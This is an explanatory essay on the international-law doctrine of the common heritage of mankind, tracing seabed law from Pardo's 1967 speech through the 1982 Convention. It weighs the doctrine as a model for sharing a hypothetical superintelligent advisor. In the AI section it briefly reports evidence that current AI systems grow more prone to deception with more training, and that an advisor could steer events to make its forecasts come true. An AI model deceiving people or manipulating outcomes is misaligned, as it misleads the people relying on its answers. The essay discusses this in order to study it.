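# The common heritage of mankind doctrine applied to a superintelligent advisor

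## What are the common heritage of mankind and a superintelligent advisor?

The common heritage of mankind is a doctrine of international law. It holds that certain resources belong to no state, and that a common body should manage them and share what they yield among all people, including people whose governments paid nothing to develop them. Diplomats developed it from the late 1960s for deep-seabed minerals, and a 1979 treaty extended it to the Moon. A superintelligent advisor, which does not exist yet, is an AI system that answers questions far better than any human expert but does not itself act in the world. If a few states or companies build one, they will be its holders, and most other states will be non-contributors, having supplied no money, computing power or staff. The seabed is the natural precedent for what non-contributors could claim, because there too a handful of countries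 had the technology and everyone else wanted a share.

### From Pardo's speech to the 1970 Declaration

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the General Assembly's First Committee to put the deep seabed under international control. Malta had become independent three years earlier. *Arvid Pardo* (Buttigieg, 2016) puts the speech at over three hours. Pardo spent a good part of the morning on geology and engineering, according to the transcript in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967).

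Pardo's main example was the manganese nodule, a roughly potato-shaped lump of metal-bearing rock. Nodules are 0.5 to 25 centimetres across and lie loose on the ocean floor, commonly at depths of 1,500 to 6,000 metres. Drawing on a 1965 book by John Mero, Pardo told the delegates that the nodules of the Pacific alone held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years' worth in known reserves on land. By Mero's figures, a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metal worth $40 to $100. The legal scholar Surabhi Ranganathan has since called this account "selective and optimistic at best, wildly speculative at worst". Galindo (2026), in *International Lawyers and the Uses of the Notion of Common Heritage*, quotes her criticism and replies that it overrates Pardo's influence on what followed.

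Pardo's legal argument did not depend on how much copper there was. Under the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf, a coastal state had rights over the adjacent seabed down to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that as far as the depth of the water allowed exploitation, so its rights extended further as its equipment improved. The Japanese jurist Shigeru Oda concluded that all the submerged land in the world was already some state's continental shelf. Other lawyers thought the word "adjacent" ruled this out, and Galindo points out that Pardo could have sided with them. Pardo preferred Oda's alarming reading because it showed that the law needed replacing. He warned that without a new treaty there would be a scramble for the ocean floor bigger than the colonial scramble for Africa and Asia, that missile bases might follow the mining machines, and that "the strong would get stronger,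 the rich richer."

Pardo wanted a treaty, and an international agency that would act as trustee for all countries. Neither the phrase "common heritage" nor the general idea was new. President Lyndon Johnson had said in 1966 that the ocean bottom must remain "the legacy of all human beings", and in July 1967 a conference of more than 2,000 lawyers and judges had described the high seas as "the common heritage of all mankind". In Buttigieg's view, Pardo added international management by and for everyone. Galindo gives more of the credit to eloquence and timing, and also reports that Pardo admitted in 1993 that Malta had wanted first to make itself better known and second to host the new agency, and that helping poor countries and reforming the law of the sea came after those aims.

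Most delegations that spoke were sympathetic. Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union asked for further study, and by 1968 the Soviet delegates were dismissing the idea as an "illusion". The UN General Assembly set up a committee. In December 1969 it told states and companies to refrain from exploiting the deep seabed until an international regime existed, but the resolution passed by only 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions and strong opposition from developed states. On 17 December 1970 the Assembly adopted Resolution 2749, the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor*, by 108 votes to none, with 14 states abstaining and 5 not voting.

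The two votes probably differed because the General Assembly's 1969 resolution asked states with mining ambitions to stop, while its 1970 Declaration asked them to agree on principles and left nearly everything practical to a later treaty. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, a campaigner for ocean governance, claimed in the introduction to Pardo's *The Common Heritage* (1975) that the Declaration had raised the principle to a norm of international law. Her reading is generous, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states as treaties do, and the Assembly itself called for a treaty to give these principles effect. That treaty took twelve more years. Odunton (2012), in *The United Nations Law of the Sea Convention at Thirty*, traces its two central articles on the seabed, 136 and 137, to Pardo's speech.

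### The five elements

Commentators usually break the doctrine into five elements: no appropriation, common management, shared benefits, peaceful use, and preservation for later generations. No treaty contains this list, and Galindo finds seven elements in Pardo's proposal, including freedom of scientific research. States and lawyers have accepted some of the five far more readily than others.

The ban on appropriation is the firmest part of the doctrine. Under the Declaration, no state or person may appropriate the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which lawyers now call the Area, "by any means", and no state may claim sovereignty over it. But this ban covers only the ground. For the minerals, the UN General Assembly ruled out only rights "incompatible with the international regime to be established", so a company working under the regime's rules could presumably own the nodules it brought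 up.

Common management means that an international body runs the resource on everyone's behalf. The Declaration describes this body only as "appropriate international machinery", which could mean a small office that registers claims or a public corporation that does the mining. Much of the later dispute over the seabed was about how strong the body should be. The socialist states also rejected the idea that common heritage meant common property.

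Benefit sharing is the distribution of money, access, knowledge or technology from a resource to those who did not develop it. It is the element of the doctrine that matters to non-contributors, and also the vaguest. The Assembly called for "equitable sharing by States in the benefits", with particular consideration for developing countries, but offered no formula. Pardo had asked that poor countries come first if mining brought in money. Forty-five years after Pardo's speech, Odunton said that the International Seabed Authority, which manages the Area's minerals, had yet to take up the criteria for equitable sharing.

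Hardly anyone objected to the principle of peaceful use, but defining it was left to disarmament talks. These produced a 1971 treaty that bans placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed. The treaty does not cover the submarine-tracking devices that had also worried Pardo.

Preservation for later generations has the weakest basis in the 1970 Declaration, which includes duties to prevent pollution, conserve natural resources and protect marine life but does not mention future people. Buttigieg takes Pardo's phrase to cover those who "still had to be born". This is a fair reading of the word "heritage", but it is an inference.

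All five leave unclear who the owner, or beneficiary, is supposed to be. Pardo never explained whether "mankind" was a new legal person or another name for all the states together, and Galindo notes that opponents later used this vagueness to deny that the doctrine had any legal force. Few delegates minded at the time. Trinidad and Tobago's delegation remarked in 1969 that the terminology mattered little so long as no state or group of states monopolised the resources. The distinction would matter for an advisor. If "mankind" means states, a government could collect its country's share of the answers and keep them from its citizens without breaking the rule.

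### One nodule under different rules

Common heritage is easily confused with three related ideas. The example of a single nodule, 4,000 metres down in the Pacific and outside every state's jurisdiction, is enough to show how they differ.

In Roman law, something that belongs to nobody until somebody takes it is *res nullius*. If the ocean floor is *res nullius*, a state can occupy the patch where the nodule lies, claim title to it, and keep others away from all the nodules there. Pardo feared this outcome and thought states could achieve it easily, because international law had traditionally required less actual control from a state claiming more remote territory.

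The freedom of the high seas rests on a different Roman category, *res communis*, a thing open to everyone that nobody can own. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote its classic defence after a Dutch admiral seized a Portuguese galleon in 1603 and the Dutch East India Company wanted a justification. He argued that Spain and Portugal had no right to close the oceans to foreigners. If the same freedom applies to the seabed, no state can close the patch to others, but any ship may come for the nodule, and whoever lifts it keeps it. For a country with no mining ship, this is scarcely better than the first rule. Grotius did require that private taking not impair the common use. Navigation meets this condition because a ship leaves the sea as it was, but a company that smelts a nodule prevents anyone else from using it.

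Under the common heritage of mankind, a company may lift the nodule only on terms that the common body sets, and some of the benefit goes to other countries, including landlocked ones that have never owned a ship. Pardo therefore presented the doctrine as a replacement for the old freedom of the sea rather than a refinement of it. Galindo adds that Pardo privately hoped to extend it from the seabed to all of the oceans, but didn't say so in 1967 to avoid opposition.

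The term "public good" comes from economics and describes what a thing is like, regardless of who is legally entitled to it. A good is *rival* if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and *excludable* if somebody can keep out those who do not pay, at a tolerable cost. A public good is neither; the light from a lighthouse is the standard example. The nodule is rival, since two factories cannot use the same copper at once. It is also excludable once it is in a ship's hold, and before that the cost of reaching it excludes almost everybody. So a nodule can be common heritage without being a public good.

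A chart of where the nodules lie differs from the nodules themselves because any number of countries can use it at once, and after someone publishes it, nobody can stop other countries from using it. Pardo's proposals included free scientific research on the deep seabed with "its results available to all". That rule would have made the chart a public good, while the nodules stayed scarce.

### The advisor

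Writers on AI safety often call a system that only answers questions an oracle. Its appeal has mostly been safety. An AI agent pursues goals by acting, and if its goals are slightly wrong, it may do great damage in reaching them. An oracle leaves the acting to people, so it looks easier to control.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a recent version, the "Scientist AI", as an alternative to the agents that the leading companies are building. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Each answer would be the probability that a statement is true, or that an event will happen, given the question and its context. The developers would train the system to explain what it observes and would give it no goal to pursue in the world.

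Answers can still change the world. A public election forecast, for example, may alter the result. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system make its predictions as if for a world in which it did not exist or had no influence, so that it could not gain accuracy by steering events. This addresses manipulation by the advisor but does not restrain a holder who acts on its answers, which is the case that concerns non-contributors.

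Two features of the proposal make that case more pressing. First, a Scientist AI is meant to become both safer and more accurate with more computing power, whereas the proposal cites evidence that current systems tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more. The best advice would therefore go to whoever owned the most chips. Second, one of its three intended uses, besides speeding up science and checking the actions of AI agents, is to help researchers build still more intelligent systems, so whoever held one advisor could use it to develop a better one.

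The superintelligent advisor still exists only as a research plan. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 surpass specialists on some hard problems, but none gives better advice than human experts on every subject, and their makers sell them largely as agents.

The advisor's answers would be more like the chart than the nodule. If it works out how to make a vaccine, one country can use the method without leaving less of it for others. (Running the system does use computing time that someone else could have used.) But the holder can exclude people for as long as it likes by refusing their questions and keeping secret the system's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough computing power would need to run a copy. Unlike sharing a nodule's metal, sharing an answer uses up almost no material, but the holder loses the advantage of being the only one who knows it. That advantage may be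 modest for a vaccine, but it may be the whole value of a military or commercial plan.

Peter Serracino Inglott, a priest and philosopher close to the Maltese initiative, thought the doctrine suited knowledge better than it suited the seabed. The prime minister had asked him for ideas about peace, and he later recalled wanting Malta to propose that the common heritage of mankind included the resources of the seabed, "but even more clearly others like knowledge itself". Buttigieg takes the remark from a book published in 2013, so hindsight may have shaped it. The 1970 Declaration urges states to publish research programmes and circulate their results, but it declares only the seabed and its resources to be common heritage.

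## What did the Law of the Sea Convention promise states that contributed nothing?

The Law of the Sea Convention (United Nations, 1982) turned Pardo's principle into detailed rules for a seabed mining industry that did not yet exist. Under those rules, countries that had put nothing into seabed mining would get a share of the revenue, the use of half of every site that a miner surveyed, a public company called the Enterprise to mine on their behalf, and a chance to buy the technology. Governments rewrote many of the terms in 1994 to meet industrial states' objections, but the United Nations (2025) still publishes the original text of Part XI, on the Area, and of the annexes on mining contracts and the Enterprise.

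A promise's value to a country depended on who owed it and how much choice they had in keeping it. The Convention created the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Under Article 187, a state party can bring a case there against another state party over how the mining rules apply, or against the International Seabed Authority for an act or omission that breaks them. But under Article 189, the Chamber may not substitute its own discretion for the Authority's or strike down the Authority's regulations. A country therefore has a much stronger case where the text lays down exactly what somebody must do than where it leaves the decision to the Authority.

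### Who owns the seabed?

Article 136 declares the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Article 137 gives this declaration legal content by making the 1970 Declaration's ban on sovereignty claims and appropriation binding on the parties and forbidding them to recognise any such claim. The parties have no discretion over these duties. If one party began mining a stretch of seabed as its own, even a landlocked party with no ships could bring a case before the Chamber by itself. Wolfrum (1983) noted that the Convention also prohibits amendments to the common heritage principle and derogations from it. The ban on appropriation keeps others from taking the seabed, but it brings no income.

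Article 137 also gives all rights in the resources to mankind as a whole, with the Authority acting on mankind's behalf. A nodule on the seabed is a "resource" that nobody can sell, but once a miner has brought it up it is a "mineral" that the miner can sell if the Authority's rules allow. This distinction settles a question that the 1970 Declaration left open. The definition of resources covers only solid, liquid and gaseous minerals, so the common heritage under Part XI did not include the animals living among the nodules, or what scientists learned about the nodules or the animals.

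No country can withdraw its own share of mankind's rights, but it may be able to defend those rights as a whole. In 2010 the Authority's governing Council asked the Chamber for an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor mining companies. The resulting opinion, ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), briefly discusses who could claim compensation for damage to the Area. The judges found nothing that explicitly entitles the Authority to claim, but said its role as mankind's agent might imply that right. They added that each state party may also be entitled to claim, because states owe everyone a duty to protect the Area's environment. The wording is tentative, and an advisory opinion does not settle an actual dispute.

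### Benefits, technology and participation

Article 140 comes closest to a general promise to non-contributors. It requires mining in the Area to benefit mankind as a whole, regardless of where states are located, with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples who have not yet gained independence. Those peoples are the only beneficiaries mentioned who lack a state. Private citizens cannot sue for a share, since Article 187 opens the Seabed Disputes Chamber only to states, the Authority, the Enterprise and those who hold or seek mining contracts.

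The Convention requires mining to benefit mankind, but only "as specifically provided for in this Part". Article 148, on promoting developing states' participation in mining, uses the same words, which the judges at ITLOS read strictly. They held that no general clause requires anyone to consider developing states' needs, so a government has to find a specific provision that helps it. They listed several, including provisions on training, technology and a preference in reserved areas, but found none that lightened the responsibilities of a developing state that sponsors a miner. They concluded that rich and poor sponsors face the same general rules on liability, and warned that a softer rule would tempt companies from rich countries to register in poor ones. On this reading, Article 148 and the opening paragraph of Article 140 help interpret other articles but probably give a state nothing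 to claim on their own.

Under the second paragraph of Article 140, the Authority "shall provide for the equitable sharing of financial and other economic benefits", through any appropriate mechanism and without discrimination. A country could perhaps persuade the Chamber that an Authority that held funds but had no sharing scheme had failed in this duty. It could not ask the judges to decide its share, because they would then be exercising the Authority's discretion. Not all the money would be available for sharing, because Article 173 requires the Authority to pay its running costs first. What is left "may" go to member states, to the Enterprise, or to developing countries that seabed mining has harmed.

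Article 144, on technology, is softer still. The Authority must take measures to acquire mining technology and to "promote and encourage" its transfer to developing states, and the states parties must cooperate. The article mentions training places for people from developing countries and access to technology on fair and reasonable terms. A party that obstructed every such programme might be in breach, but no country could use Article 144 to demand a particular machine from a particular owner. The hard obligations were in Annex III and fell on mining companies.

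### Who may mine, and who writes the sharing rules

Under Article 153, two kinds of operator may mine the Area: the Enterprise, and states or companies working "in association with the Authority". A company needs a sponsoring state, normally its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, it needs that state's sponsorship too. No state is obliged to sponsor anyone. The operator submits a plan of work, which, once approved, becomes a contract with the Authority and gives the operator the exclusive right to mine specified minerals in a specified area.

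The 1982 text did give individual states and companies some enforceable rights. Under Annex III, the Authority had to approve any plan that met the published requirements, apart from a few listed exceptions, such as overlap with someone else's site or a sponsoring state that already held too much of the seabed. A sponsored applicant that the Authority turned down could go to the Chamber, and a contractor could take a contract dispute to binding commercial arbitration. On paper, every state party had these rights equally. In practice, they were useful to the few that could afford to mine, so miners had the best legal protection under a regime meant for all mankind.

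The rules for sharing the proceeds needed far more agreement. Under Article 160, the Assembly, where every member has one vote, approves these rules and decides on the sharing, but only on a recommendation from the 36-member Council. If the Assembly dislikes the recommendation, it can only send it back. The 1982 text reserved four Council seats for major consumers or importers of the metals, including the largest consumer, and four more for countries among the eight biggest investors in seabed mining. The Council decided most matters of substance by a two-thirds or three-quarters majority, but the sharing rules required consensus, which Article 161 defines as "the absence of any formal objection". If a member objected, a conciliation committee of up to nine members had 14 days to find a compromise, and if it failed, the Council made no recommendation.

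By contrast, a mine's plan of work was approved if the Authority's technical commission recommended it and no Council member objected within 14 days. If a member objected and conciliation failed, the plan was still approved unless the Council rejected it by consensus, leaving out the states that had applied or sponsored the applicant. Thirty developing states therefore could not stop a recommended mine if one other member disagreed. The drafters probably wanted to reassure investors that they would not lose their sites for political reasons. Because one investor state could hold up the sharing of money indefinitely, non-contributors could not use their majority in the Assembly to pay themselves.

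Article 155 offered them more power in the long run. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, the Assembly would have to call a conference to review the whole system. The conference would consider, among other things, whether mining had benefited mankind as a whole and whether reserved areas had been mined as effectively as the others. If it failed to agree within five years, three-quarters of the states parties could adopt amendments, which would bind every party a year after three-quarters had ratified them. The amendments would not affect existing contracts. A large enough majority of countries without mines could therefore change the terms for countries with them, but no sooner than twenty years after commercial production began.

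### Half of every site

Negotiators called the arrangement for sharing the seabed itself the parallel system, because the Enterprise and ordinary contractors would mine side by side. Annex III sets out the procedure in the United Nations text:

1. An applicant with a sponsor surveys an area large enough, and valuable enough, for two mining operations. The area need not be in one piece.
2. It draws a line that divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value.
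3. It gives the Authority all its data on both parts. For nodules this means maps, samples, the abundance of the nodules and their metal content.
4. Within 45 days, the Authority decides which part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing states. It may take another 45 days if it asks an independent expert to check that the data are complete.
5. When the Authority has approved the plan and both sides have signed the contract, the applicant may work its own part and the other becomes a reserved area.
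6. The Enterprise decides whether it wants the reserved area, alone or in a joint venture. If it declines, a developing state, or a company that such a state sponsors and that developing states effectively control, can have its own plan considered.

The Convention reserves half of the proposed contract areas for the Authority and developing states, as ITLOS pointed out. For a country without survey ships, this was probably the Convention's most valuable concession, because exploration is expensive and the applicant paid for all of it, including exploration of the half it would give up. A developing state also has its own right to notify the Authority that it wants to apply for a reserved area, though the Enterprise has priority. The state must still show the money and skill that Annex III requires of every applicant.

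The procedure is a version of an old method of fair division in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Macmillan's *Divide-and-Choose*, a chapter in a mathematics textbook, uses the seabed treaty as its opening example, though it says the Enterprise chooses, whereas the treaty gives the choice to the Authority. It cites an early case in Genesis, where Abram offers to divide the land and Lot picks the plain of Jordan. The cutter does best by dividing evenly. Suppose the whole area is worth V and the applicant divides it into parts worth x and V − x. If the Authority always takes the better part, the applicant keeps the smaller one, which is largest when x is half of V. The Authority doesn't have to trust the applicant or do any surveying to get a fair half.

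This assumes that the Authority can tell which part is better, but on the seabed everything it knows comes from the applicant. If the two parts looked identical and the Authority tossed a coin, the applicant would still get half the value on average, however unevenly it had drawn the line. The applicant can exploit the Authority's ignorance only if it can predict the choice. Macmillan observes that somebody who knows nothing of the other side's preferences should want to choose, while somebody who knows them may do better as the divider.

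Suppose an applicant divides a site into two parts. After ordinary costs, the nodules in the first are worth $1.0 billion and those in the second $1.1 billion. But the second part has rough ground, and the applicant's engineers know from testing their collector that mining it will cost an extra $300 million, so it is really worth $800 million. An Authority that compares abundance and metal content will reserve the second part. The applicant will keep the better one, having given up $800 million of the $1.8 billion total instead of $900 million. This would breach the applicant's duty to divide the area equally, but the breach might be hard to detect. The Annex III data list does not include mining costs or equipment performance, and the independent expert checks only whether the data are complete, not whether the two parts are equal.

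An applicant could also survey one part thoroughly and the other sparsely, since it has to hand over only the data it obtained. The Authority could remedy this by employing its own geologists and mining engineers, or by surveying a sample of the sites itself, but that would bring back some of the expense the method was meant to avoid.

### The Enterprise and its technology

A reserved area is no use to anyone who cannot mine it, so the Convention created the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, to dig up the nodules, ship and process them, and sell the metal. Under its statute, Annex IV, the Assembly would elect a governing board of 15 people, each with one vote, who were not to take instructions from any government. The company would have to follow the Assembly's general policies and the Council's directives, but would otherwise run its own affairs "in accordance with sound commercial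 principles".

The Convention required states parties to finance the Enterprise's first mine. Annex IV left the amount to a preparatory commission but fixed how to raise it. States parties would provide half as long-term, interest-free loans, divided according to the UN's scale for its regular budget. The Enterprise would borrow the other half at interest, and the states parties would guarantee that debt on the same scale. If the first mine cost $1 billion, a country that pays 25 per cent of the UN budget would have lent $125 million and guaranteed another $125 million. A country that pays 0.01 per cent would have lent $50,000 and guaranteed the same amount. These figures ignore an adjustment to the scale for states that are not UN members. Each party had to deposit promissory notes for its share of the loans within 60 days of the treaty entering into force or within 30 days of depositing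 its own ratification or accession, whichever came later. The Enterprise would repay commercial lenders before governments.

Every party therefore had to contribute at least something, even the poorest, and all of them paid dues towards the Authority's running costs until it earned enough to cover them. But contributions roughly followed national income, while benefits were to favour developing states, so the Enterprise would have moved resources from rich countries to poor ones even if it never made a profit. For up to ten years after it began commercial production, the Enterprise could also keep all its net income and was exempt from the payments that other miners made to the Authority. After that, the Assembly would decide how much it could hold in reserve, and the rest would go to the Authority.

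In 1982 a few industrial companies had the equipment and the know-how, so money alone would not have been enough. Every mining contract therefore obliged the contractor to supply the technology it was using to the Enterprise, under licence and on fair and reasonable commercial terms. The Authority could invoke this duty if the Enterprise could not find suitable technology on such terms on the open market. If the technology belonged to somebody else, the contractor could not use it in the Area without the owner's written assurance that the Enterprise could have it on the same basis. A developing state that applied to mine the reserved half of a contractor's site had the same claim, provided that the Enterprise had not already made a claim on that contractor and that the technology would not pass to a third country.

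Contractors would be paid for their technology, and commercial arbitrators would decide whether a price was fair. A contractor who asked too much had 45 days to make a better offer before the Authority could act. For other breaches, a contractor risked a fine or the loss of its contract. The duty to sell lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. If the Enterprise still couldn't get what it needed, the Council or the Assembly could convene the states with access to the technology, and those states had to take "effective measures" to make it available.

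Annex III defines technology to include specialised equipment, manuals, designs, operating instructions, training and "technical advice and assistance", along with the legal right to use them. The 1982 text therefore included a claim to expert advice at a fair price, even from people who would have preferred not to share it. The claim covered only the advice needed to run a seabed mine, and the contractor had accepted it as a condition of getting the site.

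Annex III also required each contractor to set up practical training programmes for staff of the Authority and of developing states. This cost the contractor little and gave away no trade secrets directly, but in the long run a country needs its own engineers to judge whether the machines it buys are any good.

### Protection for countries that mine on land

Some developing countries had reason to fear seabed mining, because they lived by exporting the same metals. Part XI promised them that it would not flood the market. For a period of up to 25 years, Article 151 capped the total amount of nickel that the Authority could license from nodules in any year. Let N(t) be the trend value of world nickel consumption in year t, and let p be the year when commercial production starts. The ceiling for a later year y was

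[N(p − 1) − N(p − 6)] + 0.6 × [N(y) − N(p − 1)].

Seabed miners could supply up to the growth in demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. The drafters based the trend on a regression of the previous 15 years' consumption, with special rules for growth below 3 per cent a year. If consumption started at 700,000 tonnes and grew by 3 per cent a year, the ceiling in the first year of production would be about 126,000 tonnes. The Convention reserved 38,000 tonnes of the total for the Enterprise and limited each operation to 46,500, which would have left slightly too little for two operations of the maximum size.

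If prices fell anyway, the Assembly was to set up compensation or other help for developing countries whose export earnings or economies suffered seriously. Again, it could act only on the Council's recommendation, and the text gave no amounts. The cap was firmer protection because it was a number the Authority had to respect when issuing licences, and a country could check it.

### What miners would pay, and what coastal states pay

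The Convention specified what miners would pay in detail, but not what share each country would receive. Annex III set a fee of $500,000 for each application and $1 million a year from the signing of the contract. Once production began, the contractor could choose between two payment schedules. Under the simpler one, it would pay 5 per cent of the market value of the processed metals for the first ten years and 12 per cent after that, with the annual fee as a minimum. Under the other, it would pay a lower charge on that value, 2 per cent at first and 4 per cent later, plus a share of the profits attributable to mining. That share rose with the rate of return. For profits above a 20 per cent return, it was 50 per cent until the contractor had recovered its development costs with interest, and 70 per cent after that.

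A mine that sold $500 million worth of metal a year would have paid $25 million under the simple schedule in each of its early years. Divided equally among 170 countries, this would have been about $147,000 each, before the Authority deducted its expenses. One mine could not have made much difference to any country's development. The hopes of 1967 depended on many mines, or on a formula that gave most of the money to a few very poor countries.

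Article 82 of the Convention, which is outside Part XI, also provides for payments to states that contributed nothing. The continental shelf is not part of the common heritage, since the coastal state has exclusive rights over its minerals. But the coastal state must pay on any minerals, including oil and gas, that it or its licensees extract from the shelf more than 200 nautical miles from the coast. Nothing is due for a site's first five years of production. The rate is 1 per cent of the value or volume of production in the sixth year, and it rises by one percentage point a year to 7 per cent in the twelfth year, where it stays. The coastal state can pay in money or in kind.

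The International Seabed Authority's *Issues Associated with the Implementation of Article 82* (2009) describes the Article 82 payment as a *quid pro quo*. The negotiators let coastal states extend their shelves as far as 350 miles in many cases, and every extension made the Area smaller. Such claims could exceed 15 million square kilometres, compared with about 260 million left in the Area. Countries that lost part of their common heritage were to get a royalty in return.

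Suppose that one site on the outer shelf and another in the Area each produce $1 billion of minerals a year for 20 years. The coastal state would pay $840 million under Article 82, or 4.2 per cent of the total. A contractor on Annex III's simple schedule would pay $1.7 billion, or 8.5 per cent. (This treats the value of raw production and of processed metal as the same, which does not much favour either side.) Article 82 also left the coastal state in full control of its site, with no obligation to reserve half of it or to sell technology.

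It was also more definite than most of what Part XI offered. The treaty fixes who owes the money, on what, from when and at what rate, so the International Seabed Authority can decide only how to share it out. The payments pass through the Authority to the states parties "on the basis of equitable sharing criteria", with attention to the least developed and the landlocked, and these criteria need the same consensus in the Council as the sharing rules for the Area. The Authority acknowledged in 2009 that the criteria were ambiguous. It presumed that taking developing states' needs into account meant giving them preference, but could not say whether a country short of basic livelihoods should rank equally with one that wanted to import less energy. A later Authority paper proposed starting with each country's share of world population and adjusting for income, a method it described as suitable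 for both these payments and revenue from the Area.

Whether a state has to pay under Article 82 depends more on its geography than on its wealth. A developing state is exempt only for a mineral of which it is a net importer, so a poor country that exports oil from its outer shelf has to pay. By May 2009, more than 70 states had submitted full or preliminary claims to an outer shelf, and all but about 15 were developing countries. Twenty-seven years after the signing, no payment had yet fallen due because no site beyond 200 miles had produced for long enough. The Authority thought then that the first revenue might come as early as 2015.

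## Why did industrial states resist the doctrine?

Industrial states were initially open to the common heritage of mankind. On 23 May 1970, seven months before the General Assembly's Declaration, President Richard Nixon proposed a treaty under which all nations would renounce their claims to seabed resources beyond a depth of 200 metres and regard those resources as "the common heritage of mankind". Miners would pay substantial royalties, to be used particularly for aid to developing countries. Coastal states would act as trustees from the 200-metre line to the edge of the continental margin and keep part of the revenue. An international body would license mining farther out.

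Nixon's plan covered more of the seabed than Part XI does, because it included the outer continental margins and their oil. Many coastal states, including poor ones, preferred to keep that oil, and the Convention let them. American diplomats largely accepted that mankind should get something from the seabed, but they disagreed with the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations, about what "common heritage of mankind" required. The Americans thought it meant a licensing office and a royalty, while the Group of 77 thought it meant that the minerals already belonged to everyone and that the owners should run the mining business.

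### From the moratorium to the vote

States had already disagreed over the two readings before Nixon spoke, when the General Assembly adopted a moratorium on seabed mining in December 1969. The resolution also said that no claim to the deep seabed would be recognised. The United States voted against it. American delegates argued that a ban would discourage new mining technology and would tempt coastal states to extend their boundaries, since it applied only beyond national jurisdiction and the limit of that jurisdiction had not been fixed. They also held that the Assembly could only make recommendations. Developing states came to read the resolution together with the 1970 Declaration as proof that mining outside an agreed regime was illegal. But a vote that divided is weak evidence of a rule that binds everyone, especially since the opponents included the countries best able to mine.

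Companies went ahead with seabed mining tests regardless. In 1970 the American firm Deepsea Ventures pumped up nodules from a depth of 800 metres off Florida, according to *Biological responses to disturbance from simulated deep-sea polymetallic nodule mining*. A consortium called Ocean Mining Associates ran the first test in the central Pacific in 1976, using a converted ore carrier and a suction dredge on skis, and three more test operations followed in the Pacific in 1978. But the companies still lacked an exclusive right to a site that a bank would accept as security. In November 1974 Deepsea Ventures had asked the State Department to protect its claim to about 60,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor, and the department had replied that it did not grant or recognise exclusive mining rights there. The companies therefore needed either a treaty or a group of governments willing to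 respect one another's licences.

At the treaty conference, which began in 1973, the Group of 77 wanted the Authority to do all the mining itself or hire companies to do it. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, offered to accept a temporary production limit tied to growth in the nickel market if private companies were guaranteed access to half the sites. Later that year he added help with financing the Enterprise, so that it could start mining at about the same time as the companies, along with provisions for technology transfer and periodic reviews of the system. The parallel system in the 1982 text grew largely out of this offer. Several of the terms that President Ronald Reagan later refused were more demanding versions of an earlier Republican administration's proposals.

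Congress prepared an alternative in case the talks failed. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 28 June 1980, let American companies apply for exploration licences and, later, for mining permits. It disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed and was to apply only until a treaty came into force for the United States. It also recorded American support for the common heritage principle, expecting that a treaty would define it. A companion tax provided money to be shared under that treaty. The rate was 3.75 per cent of an "imputed value" set at a fifth of the metals' market value, or 0.75 per cent of the market value. A mine selling $500 million of metal a year would have paid $3.75 million, compared with $25 million in its early years under the simple schedule in the Convention. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union soon passed their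 own mining laws.

Reagan ordered a review of the draft treaty soon after taking office in 1981. On 29 January 1982 he announced that the United States would return to the talks and would seek a treaty that met six objectives:

1. It would not deter the development of seabed minerals to meet national and world demand.
2. It would assure access for qualified miners, present and future, and prevent the Enterprise from monopolising the resources.
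3. It would give participating states a role in decisions that reflected their interests and financial contributions.
4. No amendment would take effect without the participating states' approval, which for the United States meant the Senate's consent.
5. It would set no other undesirable precedents for international organisations.
6. The Senate would be likely to approve it, so it should not compel the transfer of private technology or allow national liberation movements to share in the funds.

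The conference made some concessions in its last weeks, but they did not satisfy Reagan. It guaranteed a Council seat to the largest consumer of the metals, and it raised from two-thirds to three-quarters the proportion of parties that would have to ratify amendments from the review conference. On 30 April 1982 the United States called for a recorded vote, and the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. On 9 July Reagan announced that he would not sign. He accepted most of the Convention, but said that its seabed provisions failed to meet American objectives.

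Industrial states were divided in the vote on the Convention. France, Japan, Canada and Australia voted in favour, while Britain, West Germany, Italy and most of the Soviet bloc abstained. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) attributes the absence of all four from the Convention to the creation of the International Seabed Authority, but that explanation fits only the United States well. Turkey and Venezuela were mainly worried about maritime boundaries with their neighbours, and Israel's objections included the standing the text gave the Palestine Liberation Organization.

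### The objections and the replies

Compulsory technology transfer angered the companies most. They saw their collectors and processing methods as the main return on years of research, and the 1982 text obliged them to sell this technology to a rival. (*A pragmatic approach to sovereignty on Mars* (2015) describes miners as "strongly encouraged" to sell, which understates the duty.) They also had to obtain written assurances from suppliers who had no interest in the treaty. Some American officials worried that equipment for working at great depths had military uses. Defenders replied that the text provided for a fair price and arbitration, and imposed no duty to sell if the Enterprise could buy on the open market. These safeguards answer the charge of confiscation fairly well, but they do not help a company that would rather keep its lead than sell at any price an arbitrator would consider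 reasonable.

The production ceiling looked perverse to countries that bought metals. The United States imported almost all its cobalt and manganese, and the cobalt price had risen quickly in 1978 after fighting in Zaire's mining province. A cap on a new source of supply would keep prices up and leave importers dependent on the old sources. An investor might also spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a mine and then have to wait for permission to produce. How much the cap mattered depended on demand. If nickel consumption had grown by 3 per cent a year from 700,000 tonnes, the cap would have left room for not quite two full-sized private mines at first and five by the tenth year. Four international consortia were already exploring, as were French, Japanese, Soviet and Indian programmes, so the cap could have hurt latecomers for a decade. If demand had stagnated, it would have hurt them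 for longer, but few would then have wanted to open a mine.

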